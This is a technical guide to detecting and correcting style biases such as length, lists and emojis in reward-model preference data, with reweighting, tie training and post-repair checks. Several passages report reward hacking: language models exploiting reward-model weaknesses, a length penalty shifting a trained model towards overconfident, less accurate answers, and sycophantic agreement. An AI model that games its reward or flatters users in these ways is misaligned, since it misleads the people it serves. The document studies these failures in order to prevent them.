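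Reinforcement learning with the balanced reward model cut the average answer length from 198 to 125, compared with 261 under the unbalanced reward model. GPT-4o preferred the unbalanced model's answers 45% of the time and the balanced model's 25%, with the rest ties. On the length-neutral data the two were nearly even, at 34% and 30%. GPT-4o may be biased toward long answers, but a model that shortens its answers by more than a third has probably learned to avoid length, which is an unintended effect.

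Bu and colleagues' solution changes the reward model instead of the data. It computes separate scores for length and quality, and a third component weights the length score according to the prompt. The modified model's accuracy was 63.2%, slightly above the original's. An auditor who wants to change only the data can do something similar by balancing length only on prompts that don't call for detail.

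#### Weights that leave quality alone

With a measure of quality, the auditor can remove only the conditional difference. The weight becomes

w = P(label | quality) / P(label | style, quality)

Computing the weights takes two classifiers that predict which response raters chose, one from the quality difference alone and one from the differences in both quality and style. Suppose response A is somewhat better and much longer than response B. The first classifier gives A a 70% chance of winning, and the second gives it 80%. The pair's weight is then 0.7 / 0.8 ≈ 0.88 if raters chose A, and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 if they chose B.

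In the original arithmetic dataset, every weight is 1 because length adds nothing once we know which answers are correct. In the version with leakage, the longer response won 18 of the 20 equal pairs. Those 18 get a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 and the other two get 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so each group totals 10. The 80 pairs with one correct answer keep a weight of 1, so longer responses still win more often overall, as they should. Rerunning the raw test would therefore still show a length difference, but that wouldn't mean the repair had failed.

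The method's weakness is that it depends on accurate quality scores. If the scores are pure noise, the first classifier always outputs 50%, the second can use only style, and the formula reduces to 1/(2p). With moderately noisy scores, the weights fall between the intended ones and 1/(2p), so they remove some real quality differences along with the leakage. If the scores come from a judge who shares the raters' preference for longer responses, the weights leave leakage in place.

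Removing exactly the conditional difference may not be ideal either, because a reward model that measures quality poorly will still use style as a substitute. In the simplified model from the previous section, the weight on style is zero when μs = λrμc, where λ is the reliability of the reward model's measure of quality. With r = 0.5, μc = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the chosen responses should be longer by 0.15. Full balancing would reduce this difference to 0, and removing only the conditional difference would leave it at 0.25.

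Nobody knows λ for a real reward model. A practical compromise is to try partial corrections, such as taking the square root of each 1/(2p) weight. For the pairs with lists, this would leave the response with the list with 58% of the weight, compared with 65.5% before correction and 50% after full correction. Testing on counterfactual pairs can then show which correction strength produces a reward model whose preferences match people's.

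### Weights based on the model's behaviour

Some researchers choose the weights by how pairs affect the trained model, without specifying style features. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, did this for a nine-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 74,500 Skywork pairs. They defined style bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect responses in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the incorrect one in Normal, and the less elaborate style in Hard. A reward model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

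The method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the original data.
2. Nudge its parameters at random many times, keeping them close to their trained values, and record the loss on every training pair and on each group of RM-Bench comparisons.
3. Calculate how the losses vary together. If the loss on a training pair and the loss on Hard tend to rise and fall together, giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on Hard.
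4. Find the smallest set of weight changes that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard, then retrain with those weights.

Wang and colleagues tried a version with three targets, one for each group. They also tried a version with fifteen, which set separate targets for chat, code, maths and two kinds of safety prompt.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
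| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose by 14 points on Hard and fell by 14 on Easy. The model relied less on style but got no better at recognising correct answers, since accuracy on Normal fell slightly. The gain on Hard is probably somewhat inflated, because RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the test. Wang and colleagues also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

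The simple version cut accuracy on the Easy comparisons from 96% to 52% for harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beat a refusal less than half its length. The method had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27, presumably because they look like a preference for length. When the researchers reset those weights to 1, accuracy recovered to 83% and the gain on the Hard comparisons remained. Any audit that balances length should check for pairs like these, in which the shorter response is worse for reasons other than its length.

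With three targets, 5% of the weights were negative, rising to 18% with fifteen. Wang and colleagues handled these with what they call a heuristic: they swapped the chosen and rejected responses, so the new model trains on the reverse of some labels. A swapped pair can also affect training much more than the negative weight would have. If the model scores the original winner three points higher, the swapped pair's gradient is about 20 times as large.

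Wang and colleagues compared their method with a reweighting based only on length, which overcorrected badly. Accuracy fell to 46% on Easy and rose to 72% on Hard, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by more than 9 points. This result is weak evidence about ordinary inverse-probability weights, which are never negative. In the length-only version, a pair whose length gap was one standard deviation above average got a weight of about −1.5, so its label was reversed and counted one and a half times. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a gentler setting might have done better.

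Estimating the effects of all the pairs took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors. The weights came from a Gemma model, and they also raised accuracy on Hard for other sizes of Gemma, by 16 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and 14 points for a 27-billion-parameter one. On Llama 3.1 8B the gain was only about 3 points, so an auditor can't assume the weights reflect only the data.

#### Weights for noisy labels

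*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also learns weights, but to reduce the influence of unreliable labels. It starts with high weights for data on which the model's predictions vary between repeated runs, and low weights where the predictions disagree with the label. Training then alternates between updating the reward model and adjusting the weights to lower the model's loss on a small, carefully labelled validation set. In a comparison on RewardBench, average accuracy was 85.3% with ordinary training and 90.2% with DORM.

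DORM isn't designed to correct style differences and could make them worse. During training, it cut the average weight of OffsetBias, a dataset built to counteract judges' biases, from 0.16 to 0.06. *Patterning in Practice* also used OffsetBias but gave its pairs above-average weights. The results differ because DORM aims for accuracy on a validation set, while *Patterning in Practice* aims for accuracy when style favours the wrong response. If the validation set favours long answers, DORM will favour data that does the same. DORM also assigns a single weight to each dataset, so it can't correct a difference between pairs from the same source.

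### Choosing a method when several features differ

Dropping pairs suits a large dataset with one unbalanced feature, especially if the surplus pairs come from a single careless source. The method is easy to explain and works with training software that doesn't accept weights. It becomes impractical with several features. Five features with five levels of difference each make 3,125 combinations, so a dataset of 50,000 pairs averages 16 pairs per combination, and many combinations will have no pairs with the opposite differences to balance them.

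Reweighting is the better default when there are several features or little data, because one classifier can handle all the features together. If the auditor has answer keys or reliable quality scores, the weights should condition on them. The approach in *Patterning in Practice* makes most sense for a bias that no simple count can measure, such as agreeing with users' mistakes, if a benchmark for it exists. DORM is an option when the main problem is that some sources have bad labels.

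Correcting features one at a time can create new problems. In a set of 1,000 pairs, for example, the longer response might win 700 times. Emojis might appear in only one response in 200 of the pairs, and look balanced because the emoji response won exactly half of these. But if the emoji response is usually the shorter one, reweighting the pairs to balance length will make it win more than half.

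| | Emoji response won | Emoji response lost |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response won (700 pairs) | 30 | 70 |
| Shorter response won (300 pairs) | 70 | 30 |
| All pairs | 100 | 100 |
| After dropping 400 pairs to balance length | 83 | 60 |

The emoji response now wins 58% of the pairs that differ on emojis. In the original data, the preference for length had offset a preference for emojis, so removing the length preference exposed it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a related shift in reinforcement learning, where a length penalty shortened a model's answers but made them overconfident. The auditor should therefore include every important feature in the classifier from the start, even those that look balanced.

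If a feature marks the chosen response in every pair, neither reweighting nor dropping pairs can break the link, so new pairs are needed. In the Islamic ethics dataset, the expert's answer was chosen in all 4,899 pairs that compared an expert's answer with a language model's. A classifier that recognises the experts' style would give each label a probability near 1, so every pair would get a weight of about one half and the difference would remain. Balancing the dataset by dropping pairs would discard all 4,899.

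## Adding rewritten and tied pairs

An auditor can also break the link between style and label by adding new pairs. One option is to add pairs in which the rejected response has the favoured style. Another is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses in different styles, and label each response as chosen half the time. Both methods usually require rewriting a response without changing its quality.

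### Giving the losing response the favoured style

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual augmentation to correct the four reward models they had tested. For each feature, such as lists or jargon, they took these steps:

1. Find training pairs in which neither response has the feature.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it.
3. Pair the rewrite with the original chosen response, which keeps its label.
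4. Train the existing reward model further on the new pairs.

They made only 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature, about 1% the size of the original training set. For lists and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data realistic.

Miscalibration, the rate at which the models disagreed with the majority of people, fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and overall RewardBench scores hardly changed. But the results differed widely between features.

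| Feature | Change in models' preference for it (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than sampling error. The intervals treat the results before and after training as separate samples, although they come from the same test pairs, so a paired analysis might give narrower intervals.

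Reward models and people had both chosen the structured version 89.5% of the time, so there was no gap to correct. Adding the new pairs still lowered the models' rate to about 80%.

Suppose the chosen response is 2 points better on quality and a list adds w points to a response's score. If only the rejected response has a list, the loss is −log σ(2 − w), which always falls as w falls. Its gradient with respect to w is 0.27 when w = 1, 0.12 when w = 0 and 0.05 when w = −1. The gradient shrinks but stays positive, so with enough of these pairs, a model that initially gave lists no weight will learn to penalize them.

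Counterfactual augmentation therefore suits features that a reward model favors more than people do, and an auditor should measure both preferences before making any pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues combined new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the models' preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to people's 20.9%. The models' preference for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9%.

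Sycophancy is a special case because the models already favoured it less than people did. A developer may be happy to widen that gap, in which case the rise in miscalibration isn't a failure.

The method also introduces a new difference between chosen and rejected responses. In every new pair, GPT-4o rewrites only the rejected response, so a reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's phrasing instead of the list. An auditor can avoid this by rewriting the chosen response too, for example by adding a list and then removing it.

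### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Instead of rewriting responses, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) pairs them with prompts they weren't written for. This is meant to stop reward models from relying on what the paper calls context-free artifacts, properties that raise a response's score whatever the prompt.

For the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril, one kind of added pair combines a proper answer with a response to some other prompt, such as a long, bulleted explanation of what gives garlic its spice. The proper answer is labeled the better one, however many bullet points the other has. The second kind, a neutral pair, combines two responses to other prompts, such as the garlic explanation and a haiku. Neither answers the question, so the pair is labeled a tie even though one response has bullet points.

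The method's main attraction is that nobody has to name the style features in advance. Liu and colleagues report that it made the reward model more accurate on test data and improved the language models trained with that reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also found the method effective.

The first kind of pair may not teach a model much about close calls, since the model can get it right just by checking the topic. The neutral pairs affect more than style. Two responses to other prompts usually differ in accuracy and clarity too, and the tie label trains the model to ignore all of these differences when neither response fits the prompt. This may do no harm, because accuracy is of little use in an answer to the wrong question. Liu and colleagues suggest, as future work, filtering the added pairs and matching the responses' artifacts.

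### Why ties act only on style

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy for the style weight that their theorem predicts. Each tie is a pair of good answers to the same prompt that are equal in quality but differ in style, with the "chosen" label assigned by coin toss. The ties are added to the training set alongside the ordinary pairs, with no change to the loss.

Suppose a reward model scores one response in a tie m points above the other. Averaged over the coin toss, the loss is

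−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The average loss is lowest when the score difference m is 0. If a list gives one response a one-point lead, the model assigns that response a 0.73 probability of winning. When the coin favours the list, training pushes its score up with a strength of 0.27, and when the coin goes the other way, training pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. The average is a downward push of 0.23, which shrinks to zero as the lead disappears. Unlike counterfactual augmentation, ties don't cause a model with no preference about lists to start scoring them lower.

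In a model whose score is a weighted sum of style and quality features, the two responses in a tie have the same quality features, so these cancel out of m. The loss on a tie therefore doesn't depend on the quality weight, and training on the tie adjusts only the style weight.

The effect on the trained model follows from the earlier formula. If ties make up a share t of the training set, the style weight becomes

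style weight = 2(μs − rμc) / (1 − r² + k), where k = vt / (1 − t)

Here v is the average squared style difference in the ties, compared with 1 in the ordinary pairs. In the earlier dataset where raters penalised length, the style weight was −0.67. If 30% of the training pairs are ties with ordinary length differences, it shrinks to −0.42. If the same share are ties with length differences twice as large, it shrinks to −0.20. The quality weight also falls from 1.33 towards 1.00, the value it would have if length were left out of the model, because less extra weight on quality is needed to offset the smaller length penalty.

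Tied pairs reduce the style weight but don't remove it, because training on the ordinary pairs still increases it. They reduce it whether or not people like the style, so a developer who wants a reward model to share people's taste for lists shouldn't add tied pairs that differ in their use of lists.

#### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested ties on the hotel task, in which a small language model learned to rely on irrelevant facts such as lobby size. For each tie, they found two hotels of nearly equal utility and gave one the most attractive irrelevant facts and the other the least attractive. For comparison, they made a second set of ties in which the irrelevant facts became more attractive as utility rose, so the two hotels in a tie looked much alike. Ties made up 30% of the training pairs.

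| Training data | Facts related to utility as in training | Facts unrelated to utility | Relation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Plus ties with similar facts | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Plus ties with contrasting facts | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The contrasting ties raised accuracy by 23 points on data where the relation was reversed and did not lower it on familiar data. In a separate series of runs, accuracy on the reversed data rose by 11 points when ties made up 10% of the pairs and by 22 points when they made up half.

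The correction may have gone slightly too far. A model that ignored the irrelevant facts should do equally well on the last two tests, but this one did 4 points better when the relation was reversed. With 2,000 pairs in each test, that difference is more than three standard errors. The model may have learned a mild preference for hotels with small lobbies and few employees. Including each tie twice, once with each label, would at least rule out a chance imbalance in the randomly assigned labels as the cause.

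Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data. As with the linear models, adding more ordinary pairs didn't help. The network's accuracy on reversed data stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, but it reached about 70% when a quarter of the pairs were ties.

### Which ties to use

Some ties are much more useful than others. If a reward model already gives both responses the same score, training on the tie has no effect. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to choose a small set from a large pool:

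1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs alone.
2. Score both responses in every candidate tie.
3. Keep the ties with the largest score gaps, in either direction.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

A tie's full effect depends on how strongly it pushes the model during training and on whether that push reduces the model's overall reliance on style. The score gap measures only the strength of the push. Determining its effect on overall reliance requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the curvature of the training loss, which take a lot of compute for a language model.

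The researchers prove that the gap is still the best guide to a tie's benefit from scores alone, if the ties' style differences are normally distributed with the same pattern of variation as the ordinary pairs. The expected benefit is then proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the gap, so it is about 90 times as large for a tie with a gap of 1 as for one with a gap of 0.1.

They tested the method on a new version of the hotel task and on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to risky requests. In the second task, the safe response was always the chosen response, and the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis so that it usually had more of them than the unsafe one. Each tie paired a safe response with the same response without its emojis. Each task had a pool of 2,000 ties. The table shows accuracy on data in which the style pattern was reversed.

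| Ties added | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest score gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

The method needed 300 ties on hotels and 500 on emojis to beat 750 random ties, which is 60% and 33% fewer. Accuracy also rose when style was unrelated to the label, so the gains didn't come from learning the opposite bias. The compute-intensive calculation did no better than the score gap on hotels and did worse on emojis.

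Using the whole pool still gave the best results on reversed data, so selecting pairs from it is worthwhile only if training time or checking is the bottleneck. However, using the whole pool lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on emoji data that resembled the training set, because emojis did help to predict the label there.

The result also depended on starting again from the original model. When Moya, Matlia and colleagues instead continued training the model from step 1 with all 2,000 hotel ties, it reached only 80% on reversed data. With just 100 ties, though, continuing worked better than starting again.

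The method's biggest risk is selecting ties in which the rewrite made the answer worse. These experiments can't reveal that risk because the researchers built the ties by swapping irrelevant facts or deleting emojis, which left the two responses equally good. When a language model writes the ties, a large score gap might mean that the reward model relies on style, or that it correctly gave a damaged answer a lower score. In the second case, selecting the largest gaps would collect the worst rewrites. The auditor should have people check the selected ties before training on them, which is a much smaller job than checking the whole pool.

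### When a rewrite changes the quality

The harm from a bad rewrite depends on the method. In counterfactual augmentation, the rewritten response is meant to be the rejected one, so a rewrite is mainly harmful if it improves the response. For example, if the rejected answer about ibuprofen was "Yes, that's fine" and the rewriter lengthens it by adding a warning about kidneys, the new pair may label the better answer as rejected. The exercise example from Bharadwaj and colleagues had this problem, and they don't describe having people check the new training pairs.

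A change in quality in either direction can spoil a tie. If one response is better and the label is random, the model learns that the improvement doesn't matter. But the two responses don't have to be exactly equal in quality. Suppose that, in the earlier dataset where the model gave length no weight, ties with ordinary length differences make up 30% of the training set, and their quality differences are unrelated to length.

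| Typical quality difference in ties, compared with ordinary pairs | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| About a third as large | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Equally large | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Small mistakes do little damage, but careless ties can make a model rely on length even if the dataset had no leakage before they were added. The ties weaken the model's use of quality, which makes length a useful substitute.

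The safest rewrites need no language model. A short program can delete bold markers or emojis without touching a word. For other features, an auditor can check a random sample in several ways:

- Run the answer key or software tests on both versions.
- Have someone list the factual claims in each version and look for any that appear in only one.
- Ask experts who don't know the purpose of the study whether either version has a useful point or an error that the other lacks.
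- For counterfactual augmentation, ask people whether the chosen response is still better than the rewritten one.

Asking people which version they prefer won't show whether a pair is tied, because they may prefer one for its style. If none of 300 sampled rewrites changes the content, the true rate of such changes is probably below 1%. If 30 do, the auditor should improve the instructions to the rewriter and draw a new sample rather than only delete those 30. Length will usually be the hardest feature to get right, and it may be better to build length ties from pairs of existing responses that experts consider equally good.

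### Matching the styles from the start

Someone who is still building a dataset can prevent many style differences by editing a good response into a bad one. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that answer questions about images. For example, GPT-4o changed only the word "four" to "six" in the correct answer "There are four planes visible in the image." An ordinary wrong answer might also describe the planes' white trails, which would give the two responses different lengths.

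The researchers made 30,000 pairs this way. They wrote separate instructions for counting, colour, position and other kinds of question, because general instructions had often led GPT-4o to add words or change the style. They also kept a list of overused substitutions and told GPT-4o to avoid them. If GPT-4o usually replaced the right colour with green, for example, a model could learn to reject any answer that mentioned green.

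Chosen and rejected responses differed by an average of 6 word edits, compared with 30 to 97 in four earlier datasets. The average length gap was 3 tokens, compared with 15 to 27. In a check of 500 pairs, 97% met the researchers' criteria.

The dataset might still fail a style-only test. Wadhawan and colleagues report that the rejected response is longer in 79% of pairs, by an average of one token. If the 79% is correct, always picking the shorter response would be right that often. The true figure may be lower, because an average of one token suggests that some of these pairs have responses of equal length. Either way, matched pairs need the same audit as other pairs.

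The researchers used DPO to train models from three families on these pairs. Average scores on ten benchmarks rose by 6.5% for the weakest family and 1.5% for the strongest. The models also outperformed those trained on POVID, one of the earlier datasets. During training on POVID, a model quickly learned to rank the chosen response above the rejected one in every pair, which suggests that the pairs contained easy clues. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. An open-weight editor, Qwen3-32B, produced pairs that worked almost as well as GPT-4o's.

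Editing works best when a small change can make an answer wrong. It is less suited to teaching a model to prefer a kinder reply or a clearer explanation, and the mistakes an editor invents may not resemble those that models make. But it could help with the Islamic ethics dataset. An editor could introduce an ethical error into an expert's answer, so that both responses would be in the expert's prose and differ only in their ethics. These pairs would vary quality while holding style fixed, so they would complement ties.

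### Correcting the model instead

All these remedies require retraining. Someone who downloaded a reward model without its training data, or who can't afford another run, may have to correct the existing model instead. *HARVE* (2026) does this with a small set of matched pairs, each containing a good response and one that exploits a weakness in the reward model. It finds the directions in the model's internal activations that separate the two, then removes those directions from the final layer, which produces the score. This made eight reward models harder to exploit while preserving their general ability, and it worked better than further training. The method requires access to the model's weights. Someone who can only submit responses and receive scores has to adjust the scores instead, for example by subtracting an estimated bonus for length. When retraining is possible, repairing the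 data is usually better, because the corrected dataset can be used to train other models, while edits have to be repeated for each model.

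## Checking that the remedy worked

If an auditor reruns the original style-only classifier on a repaired dataset, a score of 50% is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the repair nearly guarantees that score. For example, in the earlier set of 1,000 pairs where only one response had a list, the auditor chose the weights so that always picking the list would be right on exactly half of the total weight.

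Corrections to a reward model's scores have the same problem. A common correction regresses the scores on several style features, then subtracts the length term. Lamparth and colleagues prove that repeating the regression on the same responses gives length a coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, whether or not the correction helped.

Checks give better evidence when the remedy wasn't tuned to pass them. From least to most work, these are running a new classifier on new pairs, measuring features the remedy didn't target, testing the reward model's accuracy on prompts where people want the style, and optimising a language model against the new reward to see how it behaves.

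### A new classifier on new pairs

Before fitting any weights, the auditor should set aside some prompts for this check alone and not use them even to choose the correction strength. Reweighted data needs one more step, because the paired test counts every pair equally. The auditor calculates a weight for each held-out pair, keeps the pair with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, and trains and tests the new classifier on the pairs that remain. Weights of 1/(2p) average 1, so if the largest is 5, about a fifth of the pairs remain.

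The new classifier should also be of a different type. In the earlier example where raters preferred 100 words to 200, 200 to 300 and 300 to 100, logistic regression finds no pattern, so every weight is 1 and the reweighted data is identical to the original. A decision tree would detect the pattern, showing that the reweighting had not removed it.

A pass should mean passing an equivalence test, on the conditional difference if the weights were meant to preserve quality differences.

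### Features that the remedy did not target

Balancing length can reveal a preference for emojis that the length preference had hidden. The auditor should therefore repeat the sign tests for every feature in the original audit, including those that looked balanced, and compare the results before and after the remedy. It is also worth testing a few features that weren't in the original audit, because nobody could have tuned the remedy to them.

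### Prompts where people want the style

A reward model trained on the repaired data should still prefer numbered steps when a user asks how to install a program. Remedies can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues found newer reward models that penalise wordy maths answers, apparently because of curation against length.

To check for this, the auditor can collect pairs and group them by whether the prompt calls for the style, not by which response was longer.

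The old and new reward models should then score the same pairs. Any difference in their accuracy comes from the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose that on 400 prompts that call for detail, only the old model is right 40 times and only the new model is right 20 times. Accuracy has fallen by 5 percentage points. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 1.3% of the time.

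### A language model optimised against the new reward

A reward model can pass all these checks and still train a language model badly. Training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of response that no dataset contains. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias doesn't remove this pressure. If longer responses no longer score higher, the language model may raise the score through another feature that the reward model rewards, such as a confident tone. They call this reward bias substitution.

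As a demonstration, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They scored each answer with a Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained the model with four random seeds at each setting.

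They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. For TriviaQA, the models also had to state how likely their answers were to be right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
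| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

An auditor who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The changes at λ = 4 could be sampling error. Those at λ = 8 are statistically significant, although the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%. The models' tendency to abandon an answer when a user pushed back did not change significantly.

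It is less clear that the pressure shifted from length to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 percentage points to 43, but falling accuracy accounts for 15 points of the 19-point increase. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower, but they did not test whether the scores had come to depend more on confidence. The penalty was also a fixed number rather than an estimate of the reward model's length bias, and at λ = 8 it made answers shorter than they had been before training. The experiment is strong evidence that a length correction can make a model less accurate, but it provides weaker evidence about the cause.

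#### A cheaper version of the check

Best-of-N selection needs no training. The auditor samples N answers to each prompt from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Lamparth and colleagues used this method, with 64 answers per prompt and five reward models, to test a length correction by Huang and colleagues. The correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the rewards.

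Across all the AlpacaEval answers, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the correlation grew slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On grade-school maths it grew from 0.08 to 0.10, and the accuracy of one reward model's selections fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Most of the other changes in accuracy were small.

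Fein and colleagues warn that a correction that works on results pooled across prompts may not work for best-of-N selection. The paired test avoids this mistake because it compares responses to the same prompt.

### Why scores on a fixed dataset aren't enough

Checking a fixed evaluation set without running a language model would take much less compute, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a set can reveal these failures in every case, even if the score uses the true quality of every response.

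The proof needs only three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The reward model adds up all three, and the remedy removes length from the sum. Before the remedy, training rewards length, which also increases anything that tends to come with length in the language model's own responses. If its longer responses are usually better, the reward for length improves quality as a side effect, and removing that reward lowers quality.

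When all features are standardized, removing length changes the average of another feature by −ρ/β, where ρ is that feature's correlation with length in the starting model's responses and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table uses β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
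|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but confidence shifts too |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting language model. They share a reward model, remedy and evaluation set, so their scores on that set are the same too. The definition of substitution counts any change in an untargeted feature, even a fall in unwarranted confidence. If length and confidence had a correlation of −0.5, for example because hedges make answers longer, confidence would rise by 0.5 instead.

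#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum for the reward and the drift penalty, that scores and features are bounded, and that no feature duplicates another. It also assumes that the evaluation responses don't come from the starting model. If they come from the starting model, an auditor who knows β can reweight them to estimate how the trained model will behave, but the estimate is unreliable if training favours responses the starting model rarely gives.

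The theorem shows that four such starting models exist, but not that real ones often differ this much. Its proof covers only remedies that edit the reward directly. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same conclusion for changes to the training data, such as rebalancing, but don't prove it. They are probably right, because a fixed set of pairs doesn't show which features occur together in another model's responses.

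A dataset test is still useful, because the auditor can measure whether style predicts the label from the pairs alone. If a remedy fails on new pairs, the auditor finds out before paying for any training. Passing doesn't guarantee that the trained language model will be better, but scores on fixed sets are a reasonable guide on average. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N selection and 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning.

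#### The evidence that can separate the outcomes

The auditor needs responses from a language model optimised against the old reward and from one optimised against the new reward. Comparing their quality and untargeted style features is enough to distinguish the outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues also prove this, though the proof is short because they define the outcomes by those comparisons. The auditor should measure quality with something independent of the reward model, such as an answer key.

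They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two starting models of different origins. They include sycophancy partly because sycophantic answers can be shorter. Among 14,375 responses to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the prompt and the model. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement with the user, although the GRPO experiment found no measurable effect of this kind.

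If quality falls, the auditor can repeat the comparison with weaker corrections. If one of them improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the remedy probably removed something useful. The spread of the reward scores also matters, because a remedy that halves every score leaves all rankings unchanged but makes reinforcement learning behave as if the drift penalty had doubled.

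Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish success by this standard. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, although in two of them the decline appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated the methods. Twelve others reported better responses after optimisation but did not track the necessary untargeted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the optimised model's responses. None of the 30 measured confidence after optimisation. This doesn't mean that the remedies failed, and most of the researchers could not have known about such a demanding standard.

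### Testing again after every filter

Developers usually change a dataset further after repairing it. They remove duplicates, drop noisy pairs and keep the examples that seem most useful, and any of these steps can create a style difference even if it isn't based on style.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) tried three standard methods of selecting preference pairs to train a reward model for science, maths and coding questions. These methods estimate how much each training pair would help on a small target dataset, then keep the pairs with the highest estimates. In the full pool of 155,577 pairs from Arena users, the chosen response was the shorter one in 40.3% of pairs.

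| Selection method | Shorter response chosen, top 10% kept | Shorter response chosen, top 90% kept | Test loss, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 41.7% | 1.74 |
| Influence functions | 57.2% | 41.3% | 1.76 |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 40.1% | 1.02 |

A random 10% of the pairs had a share of 39.9%, so the selection methods caused the shift, not the smaller sample. TracIn changed a moderate lean towards longer responses into a strong lean towards shorter ones, although nobody had asked for short answers. About 20 held-out pairs would be enough to detect a difference that large.

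All three reward models trained on a selected 10% had a loss above 0.69, which is the loss of a model that gives both responses in every pair a 50% chance. Driss and colleagues suggest that the models may have used length as a shortcut. Length can't be the whole explanation, because influence functions led to an equally high loss with a much smaller length difference. The figures also come from one run per setting and don't establish a cause.

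The auditor should repeat the style test after every step that adds, drops, reweights or relabels pairs. If the step removes pairs, the auditor should also test a random subset of the same size. A single test at the end can't identify which step caused a problem.

### What an audit report should contain

A reader should be able to repeat the audit and see where a different choice might have changed the result. The report should give:

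- the dataset's version and sources, the number of pairs and distinct prompts, and every filtering step with the style-test result after it;
- the exact definition of each style feature, when the auditor settled the list, and the kinds of prompt for which a feature counts as quality;
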